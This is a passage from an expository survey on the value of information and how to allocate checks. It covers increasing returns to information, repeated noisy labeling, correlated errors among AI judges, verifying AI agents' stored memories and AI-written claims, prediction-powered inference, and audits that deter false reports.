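If both hold, the value of information has zero slope at $\theta = 0$. Unless the information is always worthless, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people won't buy small quantities of information, that demand for it will jump at certain prices, and that people will tend to specialize in producing it.

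The check on B meets both conditions if $\theta = q - 0.5$. A is clearly the best choice at first, so slight evidence about B doesn't change the decision.

The theorem can fail when two actions are tied. If B initially has a 0.625 chance of paying 16, A and B both have an expected payoff of 10, and a check on B is worth $7.5(q - 0.5)$. Even a check with $q = 0.6$ is worth 0.75. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives the example of a person deciding how much insurance to buy. The person is about to learn that the probability of a loss is higher or lower than expected by a small amount $\varepsilon$. For someone firmly against buying insurance, the news has no value. For someone undecided, its value is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For someone who already has insurance and would only adjust the level of cover, its value is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$,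 which is much smaller.

The theorem can also fail when a check has a small chance of giving a decisive result. Suppose a check on B reveals the truth with probability $\theta$ and otherwise shows nothing. Its value is $3\theta$, which rises at a constant rate from $\theta = 0$.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that increasing returns depend on how one measures the quantity of information. If the measure is, for example, the expected fall in entropy, and the decision maker can choose the most useful information of any given quantity, returns never increase. A check on B with $q = 0.6$ reduces entropy by about 0.029 bits on average and is worth nothing, while a 2.9% chance of a perfect check gives the same average reduction and is worth about 0.087.

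An organization with many similar decisions can use this by checking a few of them thoroughly instead of all of them poorly. But someone who can buy only a particular kind of weak check still faces increasing returns. Measuring the amount of checking by the number of independent checks doesn't rule out increasing returns either. Chade and Schlee give an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the last.

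### Ranking checks for every decision

One check is at least as valuable as another in every decision if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second. David Blackwell identified this condition in 1951, and *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) explains it.

For example, reversing the results of a 90% accurate check at random 18.75% of the time turns it into a 75% accurate check. Anyone with the better check can therefore imitate the worse one, so the better check can't be less valuable. The theorem also states the converse, which is harder to prove: if one check can't be used to imitate another in this way, the other is worth more for some decision.

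Many pairs of checks can't be ranked because they make different kinds of errors. Suppose a lenient check on B always passes it when it pays 16, and passes it half the time when it pays 0. A strict check always fails B when it pays 0, and fails it half the time when it pays 16. The table gives each check's value when the alternative to B is a project with a known expected payoff.

| Alternative's expected payoff | Value of the lenient check | Value of the strict check |
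|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

When the alternative is worth 10, the decision maker needs strong evidence to choose B, and only the strict check can provide it. When the alternative is worth 4, the decision maker already prefers B and needs strong evidence against it to switch.

Blackwell's ordering compares single uses of each check. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) extends it by comparing many independent repetitions of one check with equally many of the other. This ranks some more pairs, but not the lenient and strict checks. Repeating the lenient check can never prove that B pays 16, and repeating the strict check can never prove that B pays 0.

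### Repeating a check or checking something else

If a check can be wrong, the decision maker can use part of the budget to repeat it. Suppose there are two separate choices between projects like A and B, and the budget covers two checks with independent errors.

| Probability that each check is right | One check on each B | Both checks on the same B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.375 |
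| 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.38 |

Putting both checks on the same B is better if $q$ is below about 0.68, and spreading them is better above that. A single result can change a decision once $q$ exceeds 0.625, but a check with $q$ only slightly above that is worth very little on its own. At $q = 0.65$, one check on each B is worth 0.4, while two on the same B are worth about 0.66. With four checks at $q = 0.6$, the best plan is two on each B, worth 0.56, compared with 0.53 for all four on one.

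Most research on this question concerns labels for training classifiers, where workers make mistakes and the buyer can pay to relabel an old example or label a new one. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) shows that if workers are independent and each is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This raises 70% accuracy to 78.4%, but extra labels add little when each worker is already 90% accurate. A majority can also be less accurate than its best member. If the middle worker of three is 70% accurate and the other two are equally far above and below that, the best worker alone does better than the majority once that worker's accuracy exceeds about 78.7%.

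Better labels didn't always produce a better classifier. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) simulated workers who were right only 55% of the time. Repeated labeling improved the classifier on just 5 of 12 data sets. One reason is that a simple classifier can average out mistakes. For example, a classifier that labels everyone above a certain age a senior citizen only has to learn the cutoff. A few wrong labels hardly move that cutoff, and more examples help to locate it. A more flexible classifier may learn the mistakes.

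In their simulations, repeated labeling also helped most when workers were moderately accurate. Its advantage disappeared once the budget reached about 4,000 labels for workers who were 55% accurate, and about 60,000 for those who were 75% accurate. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to images of handwritten digits and found that repeating labels became more important as the noise increased.

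Newer studies show that the answer also depends on what the labels are for. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of people would label an item when only some of their votes are known. On three collections of emotion labels, the second additional vote on an item reduced prediction error by about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

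*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for a different task, comparing two AI models so that another group of raters would reproduce the result. With a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could make the results more reproducible. Disagreement among raters is part of what such a comparison has to measure, and one rating per item gives too little information about it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose further, from 40 to 100 on one data set, when the analysis accounted for the same person rating many items.

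### Choosing which label to repeat

A buyer can choose which item to label next after seeing each label, instead of giving every item the same number of labels. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2015), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, assume that each item has an unknown share of workers who would label it positive, and that the majority view is correct. They aim to get as many items right as possible by the time the budget runs out.

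In their example, the first item has two positive labels, the second has one positive and one negative, and the third has one positive. If every share of positive labels was equally likely at the start, another label on the second item raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.1875. Another label on the first or third item has an expected gain of zero. For the third item, a positive label would support the current answer and a negative one would only create a tie, so neither gives a reason to change the answer.

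A greedy rule therefore gets stuck after labeling every tied item once, because no single further label has any expected gain. If it breaks ties by taking the first item on the list, it uses the rest of the budget on that item, however large the budget is. The cause is the same as with the weak checks on B, where a single result can't change the decision but several could.

Chen and colleagues' *optimistic knowledge gradient* ranks items by the gain from the more favorable of the two possible labels instead of the average gain. In the example, the scores are 0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.125, so the second item still ranks first, but the others also have positive scores. An item's score approaches zero as its labels accumulate, so the rule eventually returns to every item. Chen and colleagues prove that the method's accuracy approaches 100% as the budget grows without limit. The proof gives little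 assurance for small budgets, but in their experiments the method also labeled items more accurately than existing methods with the same budget.

### When to ignore an input

Repeating checks on some inputs can mean ignoring other relevant ones. In *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, Soloviev and Halpern (2020) study decisions that depend on a logical combination of yes-or-no inputs. The decision maker has a fixed number of noisy tests, then either guesses whether the combination is true or declines to guess.

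In one example, the statement is "the first input or the second is true". Each input is true with probability 1/2, each test is right with probability 3/4, and the budget allows two tests. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong one scores −16, and declining scores 0, so guessing is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 16/17 (about 94.1%).

If the decision maker tests each input once and both results are positive, the statement is false only if both results are wrong, which has probability 1/16. The statement is then true with probability 93.75%, just below the threshold. If the decision maker instead tests the first input twice and both results are positive, that input is true with probability 90%. The untested input makes the statement true in half of the remaining cases, which raises the statement's probability to 95%. The best strategy is therefore to pick one input, test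 it twice and ignore the other, even though the two are equally relevant.

Other statements don't allow this. If the question is whether exactly one of two inputs is true, the answer is at least as uncertain as either input. With the same payoffs and tests, the decision maker needs at least seven tests, covering both inputs, before any guess is worthwhile. Soloviev and Halpern prove that statements of this kind, which are true when an odd number of inputs are true, require the most tests if all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

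They also searched for statements where the best strategy repeatedly tests one input but gives another, equally relevant input a share of the budget that shrinks toward zero as the budget grows. At least 15% of all statements with four inputs had this property, as did about 5% of a random sample with nine. Ignoring an input can therefore be optimal for many kinds of statement, but these figures don't measure how often it is optimal in practice, because the definition lets the payoffs be chosen to suit each statement. Their proof uses payoffs that justify a guess only after the most convincing possible results.

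Finding the best strategy is very hard in general, so Soloviev and Halpern suggest testing inputs at random and then making the best decision given the results. Random testing has a positive expected payoff whenever any strategy does. In the example, it picks the same input twice half the time, so it gets half of the best expected payoff, while testing each input once has an expected payoff of zero. In larger problems, the expected payoff of random testing could be positive but far below the best.

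### When checks share their errors

Repeated checks are much less useful if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose a second check on B copies the first one's result with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise independent, so the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. With $q = 0.75$, the two checks are worth $1.375 - 0.375\rho$ together, so the second adds nothing if $\rho = 1$. With $q = 0.6$, they are worth $0.28 - 0.48\rho$, or zero once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.58, so a moderate correlation can remove the entire benefit of combining weak checks.

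A common way to describe the loss is the effective number of independent votes. For $n$ votes whose errors have an average correlation $\gamma$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma},$$

which never exceeds $1/\gamma$. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that with a correlation of only 0.1, the vote share in a committee of 1,000 is no more stable than with about ten independent voters.

Recently measured correlations between AI models are much higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models judging the same items were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different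 families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another version from a family already included. The full panel still did better than any single judge.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three language models made predictions about stocks. Their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors were independent, but the correlation was 0.96 and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. Asking the same model again is usually no better. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 on an estimated scale, and taking a majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

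The effective number can be too optimistic because it describes average behavior. *Odds Law* proves that if voters share a blind spot that makes each more likely to be wrong than right on 5% of questions, the majority vote of a very large group will be wrong on almost exactly that 5%. Adding votes helps with the other questions but makes a wrong majority more likely on these. A check with a different source of error may therefore be worth more than repeating the most accurate check.

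### When the decision maker can decline to act

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a more important decision does not always justify more checking if the decision maker can decline to act. They study AI agents that store information from earlier sessions and may later act on it when it is out of date. In their example, an agent has a customer's address from 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but not a valuable item.

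Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, declining to ship costs 10, and a check costs 1 and is right 90% of the time. The chance that the address is wrong falls to about 1.2% if the check confirms it and rises to 50% if the check contradicts it. The best first step depends on the loss from shipping to a wrong address.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Value of the check before its cost | Best first step |
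|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Ship |
| 50 | 2.7 | Check |
| 100 | 7.2 | Check |
| 400 | 4.2 | Check |
| 1,000 | 0 | Decline |

When the loss is 10, the agent should ship even after a bad result, so the check is worthless. When the loss is 1,000, even a 1.2% chance of error has an expected loss of about 12, which is more than the cost of declining. The agent should decline regardless of the result, so the check is again worthless. The check is worth its cost for losses from about 31 to 720.

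Wang and colleagues prove that any single check that can be wrong has such an upper limit, whereas a perfect check has none because a confirmed address is safe however high the stakes. In this example, a perfect check would be worth 9 whenever the loss is 100 or more.

The limit applies to one check used once. With a possible loss of 1,000, either of two independent checks is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 6.3 because two confirmations reduce the chance of error to about 0.14%. The agent should buy both instead of declining. If both checks rely on the same outdated record, however, the second adds nothing and the agent should decline.

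Wang and colleagues built a program that looks for pairs of checks that are worthwhile together when no single check seems worthwhile. In one set of tests in a simulated environment, the program allowed 17% of safe actions without this step and 100% with it, and allowed no harmful actions in either case. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

In another test, the program checked 0% of cases with low possible losses, 15.8% with medium ones and 62.8% with high ones. This supports the predicted rise in checking. Checking was still increasing at the highest level tested, so the evidence for the later collapse comes from the proof rather than this test.

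In the main test, the program spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that didn't adapt to results, and neither version allowed a harmful action based on outdated information. But the program acted in only 44% of cases, so part of its safety came from not acting. In a second environment, the core of the method spent 21.3% less on checks than the non-adaptive version but completed 28% of tasks instead of 30.5%. There, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that it had approved.

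## Using cheap signals to decide what to check

A check that is too unreliable to change a decision can still help decide where to use a better one. An editor might skim the abstracts of 1,000 papers in a week but have the money to reproduce the experiments in only ten. The editor's impression of each abstract is a *screening score*, a cheap but noisy indication, available for every item, of whether the item is worth checking.

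### How much a screening score can help

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives an upper limit on what such a score can contribute. Suppose there are $K$ items and a budget for $B$ checks. A share $p$ of the items is useful, and a check on a useful item gives on average $I$ bits of information about whatever the decision maker wants to know. A check on any other item gives none. The quality of the score, $J$, is the number of bits it gives, on average, about whether an item is useful. The total information from the checks is then at most

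$$I B\left(p + c\sqrt{\frac{JK}{B}}\right), \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.59.$$

The expression in parentheses is an upper bound on the hit rate, the share of checked items that turn out to be useful. Random checks have a hit rate of $p$, and the square-root term is the most the score can add to that.

The proof starts from the fact that the scores determine which items to check, so the choice contains at most $J$ bits per item about usefulness. If the decision maker checks only a fraction $B/K$ of the items, there are at most $JK/B$ bits for each checked item, even if all the information is concentrated on them. By Pinsker's inequality, $D$ bits of this kind can change a probability by at most $c\sqrt{D}$.

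For the editor, let $K = 1000$, $B = 10$, $p = 0.01$ and $J = 0.001$ bits. The score is very weak, since knowing for certain whether a paper is useful would take about 0.08 bits. But $JK/B = 0.1$ and $0.59 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.19$, so the upper limit on the hit rate rises from 1% to about 20%.

No score of this quality can reach a 20% hit rate, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when useful items are rare. Solving for the hit rate without the inequality gives a maximum of about 6.5%. A score would reach that maximum if it flagged one paper in a hundred, and 6.5% of the flagged papers were useful, compared with just under 1% of the others. More ordinary scores have lower hit rates.

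| How the editor chooses ten papers | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Highest scores, when scores follow a bell curve | 2–3% |
| Highest scores, with the best possible score of this quality | 6.5% |
| Upper limit from the formula | 19.6% |

The formula is more reliable as a guide to how the gain grows. Lei You proves that if the score is weak and the budget covers a fixed share of the items, checking the highest-scoring ones adds information in proportion to $\sqrt{JKB}$, as in the upper limit. Doubling the quality of the score then increases its contribution by about 41%.

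If the editor keeps the budget at ten checks but screens 100,000 papers instead of 1,000, the square-root term becomes ten times as large. The score's contribution, however, depends on how much the top ten scores improve. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top ten rises from about 2.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the contribution grows by only about half. In general, the contribution for a bell curve grows like $\sqrt{\ln(K/B)}$. If the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common, it can grow as a power of $K/B$. For example, under a Pareto tail with exponent 4, screening 100 times as many papers makes the contribution about four times as large. As a practical test, Lei You suggests doubling the number of items screened and seeing whether the best few improve.

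The model assumes that items are independent, that every check uses the same amount of the budget, and that the score indicates only whether an item is worth checking, not what the check will find. It also assumes that nobody writes items to fool the screen. Results from a simulation with 10,000 items and four strengths of score closely matched the theory, but the scores were generated from the model, so the simulation doesn't show how often real scores have heavy tails.

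The model also measures success in bits, but a check can provide information that cannot change the decision, as with project C. A decision maker should therefore prefer a score that predicts the value of a check.

### Spot checks of a long document

Checking the highest-scoring items makes sense for finding useful ones. But the simplest way to learn whether the unchecked items can be trusted is to check a random sample.

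Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply this to documents written by AI, which can contain far more claims than a reviewer has time to verify. In their model, a reliable document has no false claims and an unreliable one has $f$ false claims among $n$. The reviewer checks $b$ claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. An unreliable document passes with probability

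$$q = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b},$$

which is the number of samples that avoid every false claim divided by the number of all possible samples. A reliable document always passes. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, a document that has passed is therefore reliable with probability $1/(1+q)$. To be 80% confident, the reviewer needs $q$ to be at most 0.25.

Suppose a document has ten claims, two of which are false if it is unreliable. With four checks, 70 of the 210 possible samples miss both false claims, so $q$ is 1/3 and a pass gives only 75% confidence. With five checks, 56 of 252 samples miss them, so $q$ falls to 0.222 and confidence rises to 81.8%, which is enough.

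A document with 80 claims and the same two possible errors needs 40 checks. The reviewer has to check about half of the claims however long the document is, because each false claim must have roughly an even chance of being in the sample. Reaching 90% confidence requires checking seven claims in a document of ten and 53 in a document of 80. If an unreliable document has only one false claim, even 80% confidence requires checking three quarters of the claims.

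The effect on the decision can be abrupt. Suppose accepting a reliable document gains 1, accepting an unreliable one loses 4, and rejecting either gains 0. The reviewer should then accept a document only if they are at least 80% confident that it is reliable. For the 80-claim document, the first 39 checks together are worth nothing, because the reviewer would reject the document even if every claim checked had passed. If the 40th also passes, accepting becomes slightly better than rejecting, so the 40 checks together are worth about 0.006. This is another case of increasing returns, and a greedy rule would never start checking.

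Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on sets of claims from FEVEROUS, which labels each claim by whether text and tables support it. They assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable sets of each size and ran 20 random spot checks on each set. The table gives the results for five checks and two false claims.

| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sets that passed | 22.0% | 88.0% |
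| All sets that passed | 61.0% | 94.0% |
| Passing sets that were reliable | 82.0% | 53.2% |

Longer sets passed more often, but passing was weaker evidence that a set was reliable. With 80 claims, the chance that a passing set was reliable was little better than the even odds the reviewer started with. Results on FEVER, a similar collection based only on text, were almost identical. Set size mattered much less when the number of errors grew with it. With 20% of the claims false, the share of passing sets that were reliable fell only from 81.9% to 76.1%.

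These tests mainly confirm the arithmetic, because the labels served as perfect checks and the researchers set the number of errors. In real documents, the errors may be related, some claims matter more than others, and the reviewer doesn't know how many errors to expect.

A screening score could reduce the number of checks needed. If the reviewer knew that any false claims were among the 20 most doubtful of the 80, ten random checks within that group would be enough for 80% confidence. But if the score can miss a false claim, a pass justifies less confidence than this calculation suggests.

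### Correcting an average

The goal is often to estimate an average or a total from many unreliable values and a few reliable ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoice records and can check 1,000 of them against the original invoices. A program flags 1,000 of the records as suspicious. Unknown to the company, 360 of the flagged records and 90 of the others are each overstated by $100, and the rest are correct. The average overstatement across all 10,000 records is $4.50.

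If the company checks only the flagged invoices, it finds an average overstatement of $36 among them. Applying that average to all invoices gives an estimate eight times too high. Assuming that every unflagged invoice is correct gives an average of $3.60 across all invoices, which misses a fifth of the overstatement, and the company could not detect this error from its data. Tax authorities use random audits to estimate total losses for the same reason.

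The company could instead check invoices at random and use the average error it finds to correct the average of all the recorded values. But it can also make use of the flags without introducing a bias. To do this, it gives each invoice $i$ its own probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample. If $f_i$ is the recorded value and $Y_i$ the true one, the corrected estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

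where $\xi_i$ is 1 if the company checks the invoice and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by $\pi_i$ is called inverse-probability weighting. An invoice with a 10% chance of a check stands for ten invoices when the company does check it, so its error counts ten times. Over all the possible samples, each error counts exactly once on average. This works however bad the recorded values are, as long as every invoice that might be wrong has some chance of a check.

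The probabilities still affect how precise the estimate is. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show that the part of the variance that depends on them is proportional to the average of $(Y_i - f_i)^2/\pi_i$. With a fixed budget, this is smallest when moving a little probability from one item to another would no longer help, which happens when

$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_i - f_i)^2\big]}.$$

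An item's chance of being checked should therefore be proportional to the typical size of its error. For a flagged invoice, the mean squared error is 0.36 × 100², so the typical size is $60. For an unflagged invoice, it is $10. The company should therefore be six times as likely to check a flagged invoice as an unflagged one, which means checking about 400 flagged invoices and 600 unflagged ones.

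| Flagged invoices checked | Other invoices checked | Standard error of the average | Random checks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | $0.64 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 600 | $0.42 | 2,000 |
| 910 | 90 | $0.95 | 480 |

The best plan makes 1,000 checks as good as 2,000 random ones. The last plan does worse than ignoring the flags, even though focusing on suspicious invoices sounds reasonable. Each unflagged invoice has only a 1% chance of being checked, so finding one error among them adds 100 errors to the estimate, and finding none leaves out 90 real ones.

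### Old and new versions of the method

Neyman's rule, from survey statistics, gives the best way to divide a sample among groups. It makes the number of checks in a group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the values in it. When estimating an average error with a separate correction for each group, those values are the errors. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, traces the rule to Jerzy Neyman in 1934 and finds that Tchuprow had derived it in 1923. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) derives a version for comparing treatments. In that setting, giving every group the same chance of a check is best only if the relevant spread is equal in all of them.

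In 1938, Neyman added a theory of *two-phase sampling*, or double sampling, which collects cheap data on a large sample and then expensive data on part of it. In a related 1946 design, Hansen and Hurwitz mailed questionnaires and then interviewed a sample of the people who hadn't replied. The American Community Survey has used the same approach. Horvitz and Thompson published the inverse-probability weights in 1952.

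*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, uses a machine learning model's predictions as the signal. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's basic formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The formula averages all the predictions and adds the average error (true value minus prediction) found in a random sample of checks. If there are many more predictions than checks, the estimate's variance is approximately the variance of the errors divided by the number of checks. So if the errors have a tenth of the variance of the true values, 100 checks with predictions are about as good as 1,000 without them. Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than one from the checks alone, so a later version multiplies the predictions by a factor that shrinks toward zero when they are unhelpful.

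Mozer also warns about comparisons between groups. Suppose a program scores essays by students who took a writing course and by students who didn't. If it scores the first group 0.5 points too low and the second 0.1 points too low, adding the same correction to both leaves the estimated benefit of the course 0.4 points too small. Checking more essays doesn't help, because the common correction cancels out of the comparison. Estimating a separate correction for each group solves the problem.

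Zrnic and Candès use a model's predictions and are more likely to check the items the model is less certain about. In some of their tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, this method needed over 80% fewer checks than a standard estimate. The standard estimate used no predictions, so the saving reflects both the predictions and the choice of what to check.

### When the screening score is wrong

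As the third plan for the invoices shows, a model that is confident and wrong gives its worst errors the lowest chance of being checked. Zrnic and Candès reduce this danger by mixing their sampling probabilities with equal ones, which guarantees every item some chance.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to choose the mixture of equal probabilities and the original score. They first check some items to estimate where the errors are, then pick the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for inaccuracy in those error estimates. In large samples, if they estimate the best mixture accurately, the result is at least as precise as using either one alone.

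One of their tests used a survey of Americans after the 2020 presidential election. A model predicted from demographic data whether each person approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, and the method chose whose answers to collect. When the model had little training data, choosing people by its uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them at random, while the mixture did better than both. On three collections of text, the researchers used the confidence that the language model GPT-4o reported in its answers. Choosing what to check by this confidence alone often gave very imprecise results, but the mixture was almost never worse than random checking and sometimes much better. The method still depends on a setting for how much to distrust the error estimates, and a bad choice can make the probabilities too equal or not equal enough.

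Another solution is to spread the checks over several rounds and use the results of each round to choose what to check next. This dependence makes the statistics harder, but Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that suitable weights still give valid confidence intervals in large samples. Their proof requires each item's chance of being checked in every round to stay above some fixed minimum.

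Their example also shows that the best items to check depend on the question. To estimate the crop yield that only 5% of fields exceed, a researcher should measure fields whose yields seem close to that level. A field clearly far below it doesn't need a visit, even if the prediction of its exact yield is poor. For the same reason, the strongest and weakest candidates in the hiring example were not worth interviewing. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the approach to measures that compare pairs of items, such as the Gini index of income inequality.

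The formulas so far assume that the screening score uses none of the budget. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses one budget for both checks and predictions. For each item, it chooses which of several models to use, then sets the chance of a check from their predictions. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) keeps a single classifier but calculates the checking probabilities by solving an optimization problem, rather than by scaling the classifier's uncertainty to fit the budget.

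### When most of the data may be bad

In the invoice example, even the unreliable values were mostly right. In *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, Black and Ye (2025) consider data of which only a small fraction $\lambda$ is relevant, such as recordings from a particle physics experiment where most events are background noise. A *verification query* reveals whether one item is relevant, but it takes far more resources than collecting the item. A researcher who needs 1,000 relevant items when $\lambda$ is 1% can simply check about 100,000 items. Black and Ye ask whether choosing which items to check more carefully can reduce the number of checks.

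When estimating a simple proportion, using the unchecked data to choose what to check can't reduce the number of checks needed by more than a constant factor. Suppose half of the data is relevant, and the question is whether relevant items are "heads" 50% or 51% of the time. If relevant items are heads 51% of the time and irrelevant items 49%, the data as a whole is heads 50% of the time, just as it would be if both were at 50%. The researcher therefore can't tell the two cases apart without checking. An item that shows heads turns out to be relevant with probability 51% in the first case and 50% in the second, so each check gives the researcher no more information than one toss of a coin that lands heads either 51% or 50% of the time.

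This is consistent with the savings on invoices, because the flags there contained information about the errors. Here the irrelevant data may take whatever form makes the answer hardest to find.

Other questions require far fewer checks. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the relevant items are spread evenly over $n$ categories, or whether at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them would have to move to make the spread even. Two items fall in the same category more often when the spread is uneven. Only these coincidences matter, so the researcher can ignore every item that is alone in its category and check random pairs from the same category.

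This method could work poorly if many irrelevant items fell into a few categories and produced most of the coincidences. But the researcher can find overfull categories in the unchecked data and split them into smaller ones before checking any items. The number of checks needed is then proportional to $n/(m\varepsilon^4\lambda^2)$, where $m$ is the number of items collected. Black and Ye prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when $m$ is well below $n$. With more data than that, a different method needs only about $1/(\varepsilon^2\lambda)$ checks, however many categories there are.

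The table applies these formulas to 100 million categories, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the exact numbers.

| Items collected | Checks |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 million |
| 100 million | 1 million |
| 100 billion | 1,000 |

Going from the first row to the last saves 99.99% of the checks but takes 10,000 times as much data, which is only practical if data is almost free. The savings also depend on the number of categories. With a million categories instead of 100 million, collecting one item per category would save nothing at these values of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$.

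The trade-off is steeper when testing whether two contaminated sources have the same relevant data. Up to about $n$ items, collecting twice as many cuts the number of checks to a quarter instead of half.

The test for an even spread also works against an opponent who sees the relevant data before deciding what to replace, with only a logarithmic increase in the number of checks. Black and Ye leave open whether every method that handles random contamination has a version that handles such an opponent.

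## Reports from people who may lie

Deciding to check reports can change what people put in them when those people have an interest in the decision, as taxpayers, job applicants, benefit claimants and companies seeking approval for a merger do. By contrast, deciding to survey a stretch of ground doesn't change the cost estimate for it. An *audit* is a check on a report from someone with such an interest. It can be worth its cost even if it never finds a lie, because people who expect one may report honestly. Calculating the value of a check with the reports taken as given leaves out this benefit.

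### The deterrence condition

Suppose a false report gains a person $g$ if nobody checks it. If someone does, the person must repay $g$ and pay a fine $F$. An honest report gains nothing. If the probability of a check is $p$, lying has an expected payoff of $(1-p)g - pF$, so it doesn't pay if

$$p \ \ge\ \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

For example, an agency might receive 1,000 reports, each from a person who could gain $100 by lying, but be able to check only 100. With a $300 fine, the threshold for deterrence is 100/400, or 25%. If the agency chooses reports at random, each person faces a 10% chance of a check. Lying then gains 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = $60 on average, so everyone lies. If the agency instead announces that it will check 100 people from a particular group of 400, each person in that group faces a 25% chance. This is just enough to deter them, assuming indifferent people tell the truth,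 but the other 600 lie. With a $900 fine, the threshold falls to 10%, and random checks across all 1,000 people deter everyone.

| Fine | Who might face a check | False reports | Lies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | All 1,000 people | 1,000 | 100 |
| $300 | A group of 400 | 600 | 0 |
| $900 | All 1,000 people | 0 | 0 |

The number of lies found is a poor measure of success here. The least effective policy finds a lie with every check, while the most effective one finds none and prevents $100,000 in false gains.

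With the $300 fine, concentrating the checks makes more people report honestly but doesn't save the agency money. When everyone lies, the agency loses $100,000 and recovers $400 from each of the 100 people it catches, for a net loss of $60,000. When the checks are concentrated, 600 people lie and the agency loses the same amount. Concentration is better if the agency needs accurate reports for a later decision, or if collecting fines is expensive.

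If some people could gain more by lying than others, the agency must also choose whom to deter. Deterring a person who could gain $g$ takes $g/(g+F)$ checks on average, where $F$ is the fine, so each check prevents $g+F$ in false gains. With a $300 fine, one check can deter 16 people who could each gain $20, preventing $320 in false gains, or four people who could each gain $100, preventing $400.

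### Why checks have to be unpredictable

These calculations assume that people don't know whether they will be checked. Suppose the fine is $900 and the agency always checks the first 100 people in alphabetical order. Those 100 people report honestly, but the other 900 can lie safely, although checking 100 people at random would have deterred everyone. A rule based on the reports can be just as easy to predict. If the agency checks every claim above $10,000 and no others, a dishonest person can claim $9,999.

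The agency should publish the probabilities, because the threat deters only people who know about it. Only the result of the draw has to stay secret, and only until the reports are in. The policy of concentrating on 400 people also depends on this secrecy, since each of them must remain unsure whether they are among the 100.

### Checking only low reports

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks what contract an investor and a business owner should sign if only the owner sees the business's return. The investor can learn the true return only through a costly but accurate audit. The contract sets a payment for each possible return and specifies which returns require an audit. After seeing the return, the owner decides whether to ask for one.

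The payment must be the same for every return that doesn't call for an audit, because otherwise the owner would always report the one with the smallest payment. For a return that does call for an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed sum, or the owner would pay the fixed sum to avoid the audit.

Townsend proves that, under some conditions on costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract requires an audit only when the return is below a certain level. This resembles ordinary debt, where the owner owes a fixed amount and has to show the accounts only after a bad result, by declaring bankruptcy. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the customer bears small losses and the insurer investigates only larger ones.

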